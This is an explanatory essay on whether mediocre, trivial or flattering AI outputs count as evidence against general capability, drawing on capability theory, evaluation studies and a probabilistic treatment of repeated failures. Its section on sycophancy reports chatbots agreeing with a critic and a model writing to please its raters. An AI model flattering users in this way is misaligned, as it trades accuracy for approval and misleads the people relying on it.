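# Whether mediocre or trivial AI outputs are evidence against general capability

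## The objection and its three forms

Large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, people have argued about how much these models can do, often based on samples of their work. Someone reads a dull essay, hears of a new theorem that turns out to be easy, or gets a reply that praises a weak idea, and concludes that there is no real ability behind the fluent prose.

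The objection draws a conclusion about capability, meaning what a system can reliably do under some workable set of conditions, whether or not it does so by default. People often extend this conclusion to general capability, which is capability across many kinds of task. The complaint may be that the outputs are mediocre, that they are trivial, or that they only tell users what they want to hear.

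### Mediocre, trivial and flattering outputs

Belcher (2025), in *10 Ways AI Is Ruining Your Students' Writing*, argues from her experience teaching African literature at Princeton that AI writing is mediocre. She writes that she used to get papers with vague arguments or no argument, but never banal ones, and that she now regularly gets the hero's journey and the conflict between tradition and modernity. One AI-assisted paper contained the sentence "Africa is home to some of the world's most diverse literary works." Belcher points out that this would be true if the continent had only two such works. From essays like these, she concludes that the machine "cannot actually think". She reasons that a language model predicts the most likely next word, which is by definition the most obvious one.

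How mediocre a text looks depends partly on the reader. In *My students compared my writing against ChatGPT*, Manzoor describes giving his writing students at University College London one of his own newspaper columns and a ChatGPT imitation of it. He expected the imitation to look hollow, but most of the class preferred it. Many were international students who had never heard of Nigel Farage or the Pulp song Manzoor mentioned. The students who subscribed to newspapers were the least persuaded by the AI version.

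Triviality is a complaint from science and mathematics, where a result can be correct and still not matter. *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, explains that anyone can chain a few well-known facts together to get a new one, so it is easy to be correct and hard to find something interesting and important. It predicts years of dispute, with some experts calling AI's ideas groundbreaking and others calling them obvious.

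The charge of triviality used to mean that the problem was easy, but it can now be made about hard problems too. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 350 AI-generated findings in mathematics. One was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, according to a Rutgers mathematician whom Roberts quotes in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit (2026) complained that the release was sloppy and that some of the proofs were wrong. His deeper objection, which applies however hard the problem is, was that solving open problems is only a proxy for the new understanding mathematicians want.

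The third complaint is about sycophancy, which means fitting an answer to the user's views or wish for praise at the expense of accuracy. Belcher has repeatedly scolded chatbots for the flaws on her list, and they agree with her, often in sentences that contain those flaws. An opinion piece in American Greatness, *Great Writers Aren't Obsolete. AI Makes Them More Valuable Than Ever*, likens the chatbot to a "teacher's pet" that works out what its trainers prefer and writes that way for the reward. If that is right, a pleasing answer is evidence about the tastes of whoever it pleases, and much weaker evidence about anything else. The piece uses the comparison to explain why AI prose is bland, which it attributes to trainers rewarding safe writing. The same training could therefore cause both the flattery and the dullness.

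### From failure to incapacity, and from success to a trick

People who raise these complaints usually make one of two inferences, and they often switch between them within a single argument. They may infer a missing capability from a poor output, concluding from a dull essay that the system can't write. Or they may explain away an output that looks good. They might say that a correct proof only recombined known facts, or that advice sounded wise only because it agreed with the person asking. Each inference is sometimes sound, but if someone makes both automatically, no output could count as evidence against their view.

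The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, name a version of each mistake. They distinguish competence, the underlying capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance, which is how well a system's behaviour meets the standard on a given occasion. A student who knows the material can fail from nerves, and one who doesn't can pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models use the distinction almost exclusively to discount successes. They call the resulting error "auxiliary oversight", which is assuming that a failure always shows a missing competence, when an auxiliary factor (anything other than the capacity under test) may have caused it.

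They call the opposite error "mechanistic chauvinism", and it covers only one way of explaining success away, which is to assume that a system that solves a problem differently from humans hasn't found a general solution. For example, a model that had only stored an enormous table of sums would fail on a sum outside the table, while a model that had learned a general procedure for addition would get it right, even if no human adds that way. A sceptic who suspects a lookup table is therefore raising a good question, and can settle it by trying new sums. But objecting only that the procedure is inhuman gives no reason to expect it to fail on any sum.

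### How a language model produces an answer

Whether a given output supports either inference depends on how the model produces its reply. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The novel explores the" it might give "theme" 20 per cent, "tension" 15 per cent and "price" a fraction of one per cent. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The same question can therefore produce different answers. Changing or reordering a few words in a prompt can also alter the result (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026).

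Belcher's mechanism is less damning than it sounds. Sampling doesn't always pick the most probable token and, more importantly, the probabilities depend on all the preceding text. After half of a careful proof, a likely continuation is the next step, even if almost nobody would find that step obvious.

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining they run the model over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and adjust its internal numbers, or parameters, to make this sum as large as possible:

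Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token that actually came next at position i, the k tokens before it are the context, and Θ is the set of parameters. Training teaches the model to give high probability to what people actually wrote. To do that well over a large part of the internet, it has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal about how ideas relate. The result is a "base model", which continues text but is not yet very good at following instructions, so developers train it further on examples of instructions with suitable responses.

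The next stage is preference training, which pushes the model towards answers that human or automated raters prefer. In the standard method, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the language model to score well with the second model. This makes the language model more helpful and less likely to produce hate speech, but also more likely to produce whatever else the raters like. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an "alignment tax", a loss in other abilities, such as factual recall or creativity, that usually comes with optimising a model to be safe and helpful. A flat essay may therefore reflect what this stage rewarded as much as what the model learned before it.

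In mathematics and programming, developers can train models without relying on raters' tastes. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for instance by testing whether the code compiles or the final answer is correct. Successes earn a reward of, say, +1 and failures −1, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. No such checker exists for an essay on a Malian epic. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives this as one reason why the same companies' products can restructure a whole code base and still fumble silly questions. His other reason is that businesses pay more for coding, so developers work harder on it.

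Newer systems also have reasoning modes, in which the model writes out a "chain of thought" of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and argued that a white cube appears dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and preferred the coffee beans. This is only one riddle, and the report notes that reasoning systems can also ramble unproductively.

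Millière and Rathkopf describe a tighter comparison by Geiping and colleagues, who built a model that can repeat an internal computation as many times as the experimenter chooses. In the test sentence, someone making lamps from glow sticks in mason jars had to get larger jars because the "blank" were too big. The model favoured "jars" for the blank after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the right answer, after more. The model and the sentence stayed the same, so the mistake can't have been due to the model lacking the capacity to solve the problem.

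An agent is a model plus a surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness calls the model in a loop, lets it use tools such as web search or a computer terminal, and feeds the results back to it. The agent can then act, observe what happens, and try something else.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The suspicion that a machine only gives back what people put in is much older than chatbots. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but not built. One note, reprinted in the notebook *Ada Lovelace* (2012), begins by warning against "exaggerated ideas" of the machine's powers. Lovelace wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

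Turing (1950) took up this remark in his paper on whether machines can think. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's evidence gave her no reason to believe the Engine could originate anything, but pointed out that it didn't show the Engine couldn't. With enough storage and speed, the right program would let it imitate any other digital machine, including one that originated things, if such a machine were possible. Turing answered the variant that machines never do anything really new by asking who could be certain that his own original work wasn't the growth of a seed planted by teaching. He answered the claim that machines never surprise us by saying that they often surprised him. He thought people suppose otherwise because they imagine that anyone who knows the facts sees all their consequences at once. Working out the consequences takes effort, and the results can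 surprise even the person who wrote the program.

Both of the inferences above appear in Turing's paper. He wrote that people have seen thousands of machines, all ugly, narrow and useless outside their purpose, and naturally conclude that machines must be like that. He attributed many of these limits to the machines' tiny storage. He also noticed that describing how a machine could do one of the supposedly impossible things makes little impression, because listeners consider the method, being mechanical, "really rather base".

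Turing proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. Modern training resembles that more than it resembles Lovelace's picture of a machine that follows orders, since nobody writes down the steps by which a language model drafts an essay. This removes her particular reason for doubt, but it doesn't establish that a language model originates anything, and Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his own view.

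### Judging by outputs

The best argument for the objection is that most people can observe only a model's outputs. They can't inspect its parameters, and would understand little if they could. Companies seldom disclose everything about how they trained a model. Published test scores may be inflated by contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which such tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice. So a professor who keeps seeing the same faults in the subject she knows best has evidence worth taking seriously. If the ability existed and were easy to elicit, some of it should have appeared in her students' papers. Turing objected that people had drawn conclusions about machines from too small a sample of what machines might be, and a sceptic can answer him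 by examining more systems and more kinds of work.

The best argument against the objection is that outputs depend on many things besides capability. In *A small experiment in academic writing*, the historian Poy (2026) had AI write two texts on a topic he knows very well, the historiography of labour in Argentina before 1930. For the first, he gave a one-sentence prompt to Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the cheapest models available, and got 1,500 words within a second or two. The text was bland and had no references. He remarks that most of the sentences would still work if you replaced the proper nouns with Chilean or Italian ones.

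For the second text, Poy used Claude Code, an agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, and told it to research before writing. It worked for about twelve minutes and came back with 22 PDFs, notes on how far it had read in each source, and a ledger matching claims to passages and page numbers. Poy gave it six or seven more papers that it had been unable to get, and it delivered the essay about twelve minutes later. He changed the model, the instructions, the time and the sources at once, so we can't tell from his experiment which mattered most. But anyone who concluded from the first text alone that AI can't do source-based research would have been wrong.

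Users often don't know which system they are judging, either. Willison points out that ChatGPT's voice mode, as of April 2026, ran on a much older and weaker model than the company's best, though people assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. Belcher's evidence has the same weakness. The papers came from students who had used unknown models and prompts, probably in a hurry. They are good evidence that AI, as her students use it, produces bad literary criticism. She could conclude from them that AI "cannot actually think" only if she knew that a capable system, used in the same way, would have done better.

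## What it means to say that a system can do something

Whether a bad essay shows that a system can't write a good one depends on what it means to have an ability. The usual starting point is the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Linguists needed it because people who know a language perfectly well still make mistakes in it.

The psychologist Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives examples of mistakes that do and don't reflect a lack of knowledge. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. Most people understand "The dog who bit the cat barked" but get lost in "the dog who bit the cat that Jay's son Ross fed barked", because the longer sentence strains their memory, even though they know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow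 a sentence in Mandarin does lack the knowledge.

Psychologists change the test to find out which kind of failure they are seeing. Babies who drop their favourite toys without any apparent concern may not know that unsupported things fall, or they may just have poor control of their hands. So researchers showed babies puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating object, as if it had surprised them.

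Changing the test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore brought up a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language, and wants researchers to compare humans and machines with the same care.

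### A conditional account of ability

A single success can mislead too. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start with the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets one vase right he may have been lucky, so we need to show him many. Their extreme case of luck is UNIFORM, an imaginary program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could in principle produce any text, so giving one right answer can't be enough for a system to have an ability.

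Now suppose Kevin does badly in a dim room. He can still judge porcelain, and would do better in good light. Together these points suggest that a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin call this the orthodox analysis, and think most people in machine learning work with it. For a language model, the background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the sampling method and any software around the model.

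This is still too generous. Kevin might get every vase right because he has already seen them all with labels. Or the forgeries in the collection might happen to be battered, and he might only be separating battered vases from pristine ones. Similarly, BERT, an early language model, scored well when researchers tested it on whether one sentence follows from another. It did so largely by using simple rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that the researchers designed to defeat those rules.

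Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which the following holds reliably across many examples of the task:

*If the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.*

They use "trying" as shorthand for being directed at X, and they don't assume that a model wants anything. They propose testing for it by checking that the output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter to X. The output needn't be correct, since a model can try and fail.

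Take the sum 23 + 34. A model that answers 57 to a plain question is probably adding. But suppose the user first instructs it to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it again answers 57. The answer is right each time, and in the last two cases it tells us nothing about whether the model can add. The two halves of the test separate the cases:

| What the user asks for | Change 23 to 24 | Write "plus" for "+" | Best explanation |
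|---|---|---|---|
| The sum | Answer changes | Answer stays at 57 | Adding |
| 57, whatever the question | Answer stays at 57 | Answer stays at 57 | Repeating a number |
| A random number from 50 to 60 | Answer probably changes | Answer probably changes | Picking at random |

A tester can also check the rival explanation, that the model is only repeating a number. If it is, changing the 57 in the instruction should change the answer.

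The full protocol has five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many test questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each.
3. Run every question through the model.
4. Using a test fixed in advance, throw away the answers that aren't directed at X.
5. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining answers under at least one set of conditions, it can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

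This account helps explain what different interventions do. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt mostly gets a model to attempt the right task, while asking for a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed when it attempts the task. Preference training can make a model attempt hate speech far less often while leaving its ability to produce it largely intact.

The test works well for sums and badly for essays. Harding and Sharadin admit that for some abilities, such as translation, any change to the input is relevant, so the second half of the test can't be applied. Essay prompts have much the same problem, because nobody can say which rewordings should leave the essay unchanged. The test also can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and for such cases Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at the model's internal computations.

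### What can hide an ability

Millière and Rathkopf sort the auxiliary factors that cause language models to fail into three kinds. One is a task demand unrelated to the ability being tested. Hu and Levy (2023) studied such demands in tests of grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. Researchers can test whether a model has learned that "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied" by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences, or by asking it which sentence is better. To answer the question, the model has to report a judgement about language as well as know the rule.

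Hu and Levy compared reading a model's word probabilities with asking it questions, using six models, the largest from the GPT-3.5 family. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a news sentence to choosing between "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Reading the probabilities generally worked at least as well as asking. Answers matched the probabilities less closely the further the question was from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a poor answer to a question about grammar can't establish that a model lacks the grammar.

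A system can also fail because its computation is limited. A language model that has to answer at once does a fixed amount of work per token, and theorists have shown that it can't solve many step-by-step problems that way. Writing out intermediate steps lets it solve more of them. With reasoning models, testers can often turn a failure into a success by allowing a longer chain of thought.

The last kind is interference between processes inside the model. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network first memorised the answers to its training examples, then developed a general method for any sum. It kept making mistakes on new sums until the memorised answers had faded. In the meantime, researchers could find a general solution inside the network that its test scores didn't show.

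### Two disputed failures

Blaming a failure on auxiliary factors need not be a convenient excuse, because researchers can check whether those factors caused it. They did so in a dispute about grammar. In the sentence "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", "know" must agree with "boys" and "watches" with "father", and the second pair sits inside the first. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) traced how an older type of network kept track of such pairs. The mechanism was so sparse that tracking the outer pair left no room for the inner one, so the network failed on the inner verb.

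Current language models use a different design, the transformer. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), transformers such as GPT-2-XL were almost perfect when the inner noun and verb were close together. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), the models chose the wrong verb more than half the time when a phrase like "under the tree" separated the two. People also made more errors on the longer version, but stayed above chance. It looked as if humans could handle recursion and the models couldn't.

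Lampinen, whose retest Millière and Rathkopf describe, noticed that the comparison was uneven because the human subjects had received instructions, training and feedback before the test, while the models had received bare sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those in the human experiment. The examples could have taught the models the construction on the spot, just as the training could have taught the human subjects, but a few sentences are very little to learn nested agreement from.

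The original comparison credited people with an ability they had shown only after practice. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for this bias, in which researchers score a machine against an inflated picture of human competence.

A second dispute, over analogies, is harder to settle. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu found that language models matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. In one kind, the solver is told that ABC becomes ABE and must work out what MNO becomes. The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. Lewis and Mitchell then tried similar problems with a shuffled alphabet, whose order was given in the prompt. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general competence in analogy.

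Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting. To find the letter two places after O in an unfamiliar order, the solver has to keep track of positions. Language models did this badly without running code or following an elaborate prompt. People have to keep track too, but they can look back at the printed alphabet. So a model might identify the right change and then lose its place in the list.

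Millière and Rathkopf say only that this could plausibly explain the gap. Lewis and Mitchell could still reply that the ability to draw analogies should include applying them to unfamiliar material. But part of the disagreement can be tested. If counting is the problem, a model should fail to count through a shuffled alphabet even without an analogy to solve, and should do much better at the analogy when the letters are already numbered.

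### Failures under altered questions

Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that failures like those Lewis and Mitchell found show what language models lack. He says high scores on standard tests are weak evidence of general competence, partly because the models' training data included many of the questions. In one comparison, GPT-4 correctly answered 65 per cent of physics questions from a published set and 26 per cent of newly generated ones.

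His other evidence comes from changes to questions that shouldn't affect how well a model performs. When researchers altered the names and numbers in a standard set of arithmetic problems, models' accuracy fell by 1 to 9 percentage points. When they added information that looked relevant but wasn't, it fell by up to 65 points, and by 17 points even for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. GPT-4's accuracy on one logic problem fell from over 95 per cent to about 40 per cent after researchers added irrelevant rules and reordered the premises. When other researchers reworded questions about facts and meanings, ChatGPT changed its answers 20 to 40 per cent of the time.

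These results make it harder to attribute every failure to auxiliary factors. The models fail the second half of Harding and Sharadin's test, in which irrelevant changes should not affect the answer. The failures also cast doubt on the earlier successes, because a model that was really solving the arithmetic problem would be less likely to go wrong when an irrelevant sentence was added.

Some of Fodor's other evidence is weaker. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was right about only 35 per cent of ungrammatical sentences, against 75 per cent for humans. But the researchers had asked it for judgements in words, a method that Hu and Levy found unreliable. He also points out that language models did about equally well on the harder and easier parts of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas human experts had a larger lead over non-experts on the harder parts. This suggests that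 the models answer differently from people, but it doesn't show that they use shallow tricks, the possibility Fodor raises.

Most of his evidence also comes from models that are now old. Reasoning models were so new in February 2025 that, by his account, nobody had published a significant evaluation of them. He doubted them largely on theoretical grounds, because he saw no mechanism by which training on reasoning steps would teach a model the structure of a problem rather than a more elaborate set of shortcuts.

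*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) gives a way to examine that doubt. Jiang and Zhai generate puzzles about people standing in a line. The prompt names the people and gives a shuffled list of facts about neighbours, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The rule is the same for four people as for a thousand. Each puzzle also has a second version with the same answer, in which some facts take the converse form ("Bob is behind Amy") and the lists are in a new order. To meet their condition for competence, a model must get both versions right at every size.

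This is stricter than ordinary accuracy. If R is the share of pairs with both versions right, D the share with both wrong and U the share with exactly one right, then

R + D + U = 1 and average accuracy = R + U/2.

With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 had an average accuracy of 73.1 per cent. But it got both versions right in only 56.8 per cent of pairs, and in another 32.7 per cent it got one wording right and the other wrong. Its accuracy also depended on vocabulary. Averaged over all line lengths, it got 93.1 per cent of the original versions right when they used "in front of" and "behind", but 70.9 per cent when they used "left" and "right". It answered "yes" to 78 per cent of the left-right puzzles, though "yes" was correct for only half of them.

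GPT-4.1 and the other five models in the main comparison ran with little or no reasoning. Jiang and Zhai also tested GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Reasoning effort | 4 to 1,024 people, original | 4 to 1,024 people, reworded | 2,048 people, original | 2,048 people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
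| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

With up to 1,024 people, reasoning removed nearly all the errors, so the model had mostly been limited by a shortage of computation. This counts against Fodor's expectation, at least for this task. With 2,048 people, rewording caused errors again, even at high effort. The method for choosing which facts to reword also changed at that size, so length alone may not explain those errors.

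When a model fails, it is hard to tell which ability was missing. The person at either end of the line appears in only one fact, so a solver who notices this can answer from that fact without reconstructing the order. A wrong answer might therefore come from failing to find that fact. In Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model in the main comparison, the correct answer for short lines could still be read from the internal activity when the output was wrong, so those errors look more like the result of an auxiliary factor than of missing knowledge.

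Jiang and Zhai acknowledge that their test can't identify the cause of a failure, and that failing it doesn't show that a model lacks all useful reasoning abilities. Their standard is also much stricter than Chomsky's, under which people who lose track of a long sentence still count as knowing its grammar. In their tests, the models could apply a simple rule reliably over a certain range, which depended on the wording and on how much the models reasoned.

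### Whether "some background conditions" is too easy

GPT-5.4 needed only a higher effort setting, which is an ordinary choice for a user. But "some background conditions" could also cover much stranger arrangements, such as a prompt that contains the answer. Harding and Sharadin exclude that case because a model that copies an answer isn't trying to work it out. Coaching is harder for them to exclude. Suppose an expert writes a prompt that sets out the complete method for a type of puzzle, and the model follows it. The model's answers will change when the puzzle changes and stay the same when someone only rewords it, so the model passes both halves of the test even though the expert did most of the thinking.

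One could tighten the account by allowing only conditions that someone could set up without knowing how to solve the problem, such as a request to reason carefully or a longer time limit. The expert's prompt would then show only that the model can follow a method, which is a different ability. Tools raise a similar question. Harding and Sharadin suggest that when the software around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to treat the combination as a new model, and a claim about what the combination can do needn't hold for the model alone.

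Step 4 of the protocol could also make the account too lenient. If a tester discards 95 of 100 answers because the model wasn't trying, and the other five are correct, the success rate is perfect but means little. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also discuss an imaginary model that preference training has made unable to attempt hate speech, whatever the prompt. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it can't produce hate speech. Their possible remedy is to require that the model have at least some likelihood of trying.

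The negative verdict in step 5 has the opposite weakness. Nobody can try every prompt, so "the model can't do X" always means that nobody has yet found conditions under which it does. But anyone who says that a model could do better under other conditions should be able to name them, and preferably try them.

People often also want to know what a system can do in the setting where they will use it. Harding and Sharadin allow for such narrower claims. Kevin could earn a living at an auction house that handles only vases he has memorised, although he has no general ability to spot forgeries. Belcher's verdict on her students' papers holds up as a narrow claim of this kind.

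### When a failure does show a missing capacity

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out the argument behind altered-question tests. If a model has some capacity, it should do well on every kind of task for which that capacity is enough, so failure on one such kind should make us less confident that it has the capacity. They accept that arguments of this form can be informative, but the conclusion follows only if the missing capacity is the best explanation for the failure.

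Often something other than a lack of ability explains a failure just as well. Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", but a model may receive the word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight. Another well-known failure is on an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his son says "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving that answer when people changed the riddle so that the mother had died, or stressed that the surgeon was a man.

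One user took this as proof of "pure regurgitation", but people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's, because the familiar form of the question prompts a familiar answer. The comparison is imperfect, since Grzankowski and colleagues concede that humans may be less vulnerable to the altered riddle, but it shows that someone can make this type of mistake and still have the relevant knowledge.

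They also point out that whether a system has a capacity depends on how narrowly one defines it. Changing the names in a problem may not be enough to rule out memorised answers. A drastic change may require another skill, as Webb thinks the shuffled alphabet did. The most informative changes keep the problem equally hard for a competent solver but stop the shortcut that a sceptic suspects from working.

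It also matters whether a failure persists despite attempts to help, as Nim's did. The failure on nested grammar disappeared with Lampinen's examples, so it can no longer count as evidence of a missing capacity. The failures on reworded problems about lines of 2,048 people persisted at high reasoning effort, which makes them more serious, though nobody has identified their cause.

The case that a model lacks an ability is strongest when researchers can show what it was doing instead. Fodor describes an experiment in which BERT learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly when the test problems were sampled the same way as the training problems. When the researchers sampled the same space of problems slightly differently, its accuracy fell, and on the harder problems it was close to guessing. The change in sampling would not have affected a model that had learned the logic. The researchers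 then found statistical quirks in the training problems and showed that BERT had relied on them, which explained both the high scores and the drop. That is good evidence that BERT hadn't learned the logic from that training. To show the same about a newer model, researchers would have to repeat this work on it.

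## How much a poor answer, or many, should count

People who dismiss an AI system have usually seen one poor answer or several, but few have traced the errors to a cause, as researchers did with BERT. How much those answers should count depends on how often a system that has the ability would answer just as badly. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the probability of a poor answer if the system lacks the ability, divided by the probability of the same answer if the system has it.

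### One answer

Suppose people send a chatbot casual, one-line requests for essays. In this made-up example, a capable system, meaning one that would write good essays under better conditions, gives mediocre answers to 70 per cent of the requests, and an incapable system gives them to 98 per cent. Skilled elicitation, such as clearer instructions, examples or more time to reason, cuts the capable system's rate to 10 per cent but leaves the incapable system's at 98 per cent.

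| Request | Answer | Capable system | Incapable system | What the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | Mediocre | 70% | 98% | Incapacity, 1.4 to 1 |
| Casual | Good | 30% | 2% | Capability, 15 to 1 |
| Skilled elicitation | Mediocre | 10% | 98% | Incapacity, 9.8 to 1 |
| Skilled elicitation | Good | 90% | 2% | Capability, 45 to 1 |

Someone who starts out thinking capability and incapacity equally likely should put the probability of incapacity at 58 per cent after one mediocre answer to a casual request. If the answer is good instead, they should put the probability of capability at 94 per cent. If the answer is mediocre despite skilled elicitation, they should put the probability of incapacity at 91 per cent. This mediocre answer is stronger evidence than the first, even if both are equally dull, because a capable system would seldom give one after skilled elicitation.

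A good answer is strong evidence of capability here only because incapable systems rarely give one. If an incapable system could produce apparently good answers 20 per cent of the time, by copying from its training data or telling easily pleased readers what they want to hear, a good answer would favour capability by only 1.5 to 1. People who call an impressive answer trivial or flattering are in effect claiming that incapable systems often produce such answers. They may be right, and they can check by giving the same task to a system they know to be weak.

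A sceptic may also reject the 70 per cent, because a good writer doesn't botch most of what people ask for. If a capable system failed on only 20 per cent of casual requests, and an imaginary incapable one on 98 per cent, one mediocre answer would count 4.9 to 1 against capability. The capable system's failure rate can be measured too. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents financial auditing tasks and ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort. It passed 71 per cent of its attempts at the highest level and 24 per cent at the lowest, so a model that can do most of these tasks still fails about three-quarters of the time when it reasons little. Compared with the same imaginary incapable system, a failure would count 1.3 to 1 at the lowest effort and 3.4 to 1 at the highest.

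### Ten poor answers

Weak evidence can add up. With the made-up numbers, a capable system would give ten mediocre answers in a row to casual requests with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent, and an incapable system would do so with probability 0.98¹⁰, or 82 per cent. Ten such answers therefore favour incapability by about 29 to 1, which is the single-answer ratio of 1.4 raised to the tenth power.

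That multiplication is valid only if the answers are independent once we know whether the system is capable, meaning that seeing one answer doesn't help us predict the next. Ten replies to the same prompt don't meet this condition. Suppose the capable system always writes a mediocre essay when a prompt is too vague, as 70 per cent of casual prompts are, and a good one otherwise, while the incapable system always writes a mediocre one on 98 per cent of prompts and a good one on the rest. After one reply, we would know how good the next nine would be, so ten mediocre replies would favour incapability by 1.4 to 1, the same as one.

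Real systems fall between these extremes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, compare repeated attempts at one problem to a survey that interviews several people from each household. Members of a household tend to resemble each other, so ten of them tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

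Here n is the number of attempts at each problem, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same problem. If ρ is 0, every attempt counts in full. If ρ is 0.5, ten attempts count as much as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of attempts counts as more than two independent ones.

Bay and Yearick calculated ρ, the correlation between attempts at the same problem, from records in which two Llama 3 models had attempted each of a set of mathematics problems up to 10,000 times. It was between 0.41 and 0.61. For estimating how well a model would do on the whole test, 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information as two independent observations. The correlation arises because some problems are harder than others, which is true for any model that solves some problems and fails at others, including models newer and stronger than these two.

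They also looked for another source of correlation by comparing five separate sessions on the same problems in records of a very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed from one session to the next. Repeated attempts at a problem therefore behave like tosses of the same biased coin. They give a very good estimate of the model's success rate on that problem but little information about its success rate on the next one.

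In the essay example, a correlation of 0.5 would weaken the evidence from ten mediocre replies to one prompt. If success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution, a standard choice that Bay and Yearick also use, the ten replies favour incapacity by about 2.5 to 1 instead of 29 to 1.

Using ten different prompts helps, but the failures can still share a cause. All ten prompts may go to the same weak model, come from the same hurried user, or concern the kind of work the system does worst. In the audit tests, the average pass rate across eleven models was 95 per cent for checking that a company's list of journal entries was complete, but 4 per cent for checking what customers owed the company. A tester who used only the second kind of task could collect dozens of failures without learning that the models did well at the first. A run of failures counts for more when the tester has varied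 the subject, the wording and the model's settings.

### What a run of failures can rule out

A run of failures also limits how high the success rate can be. If a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

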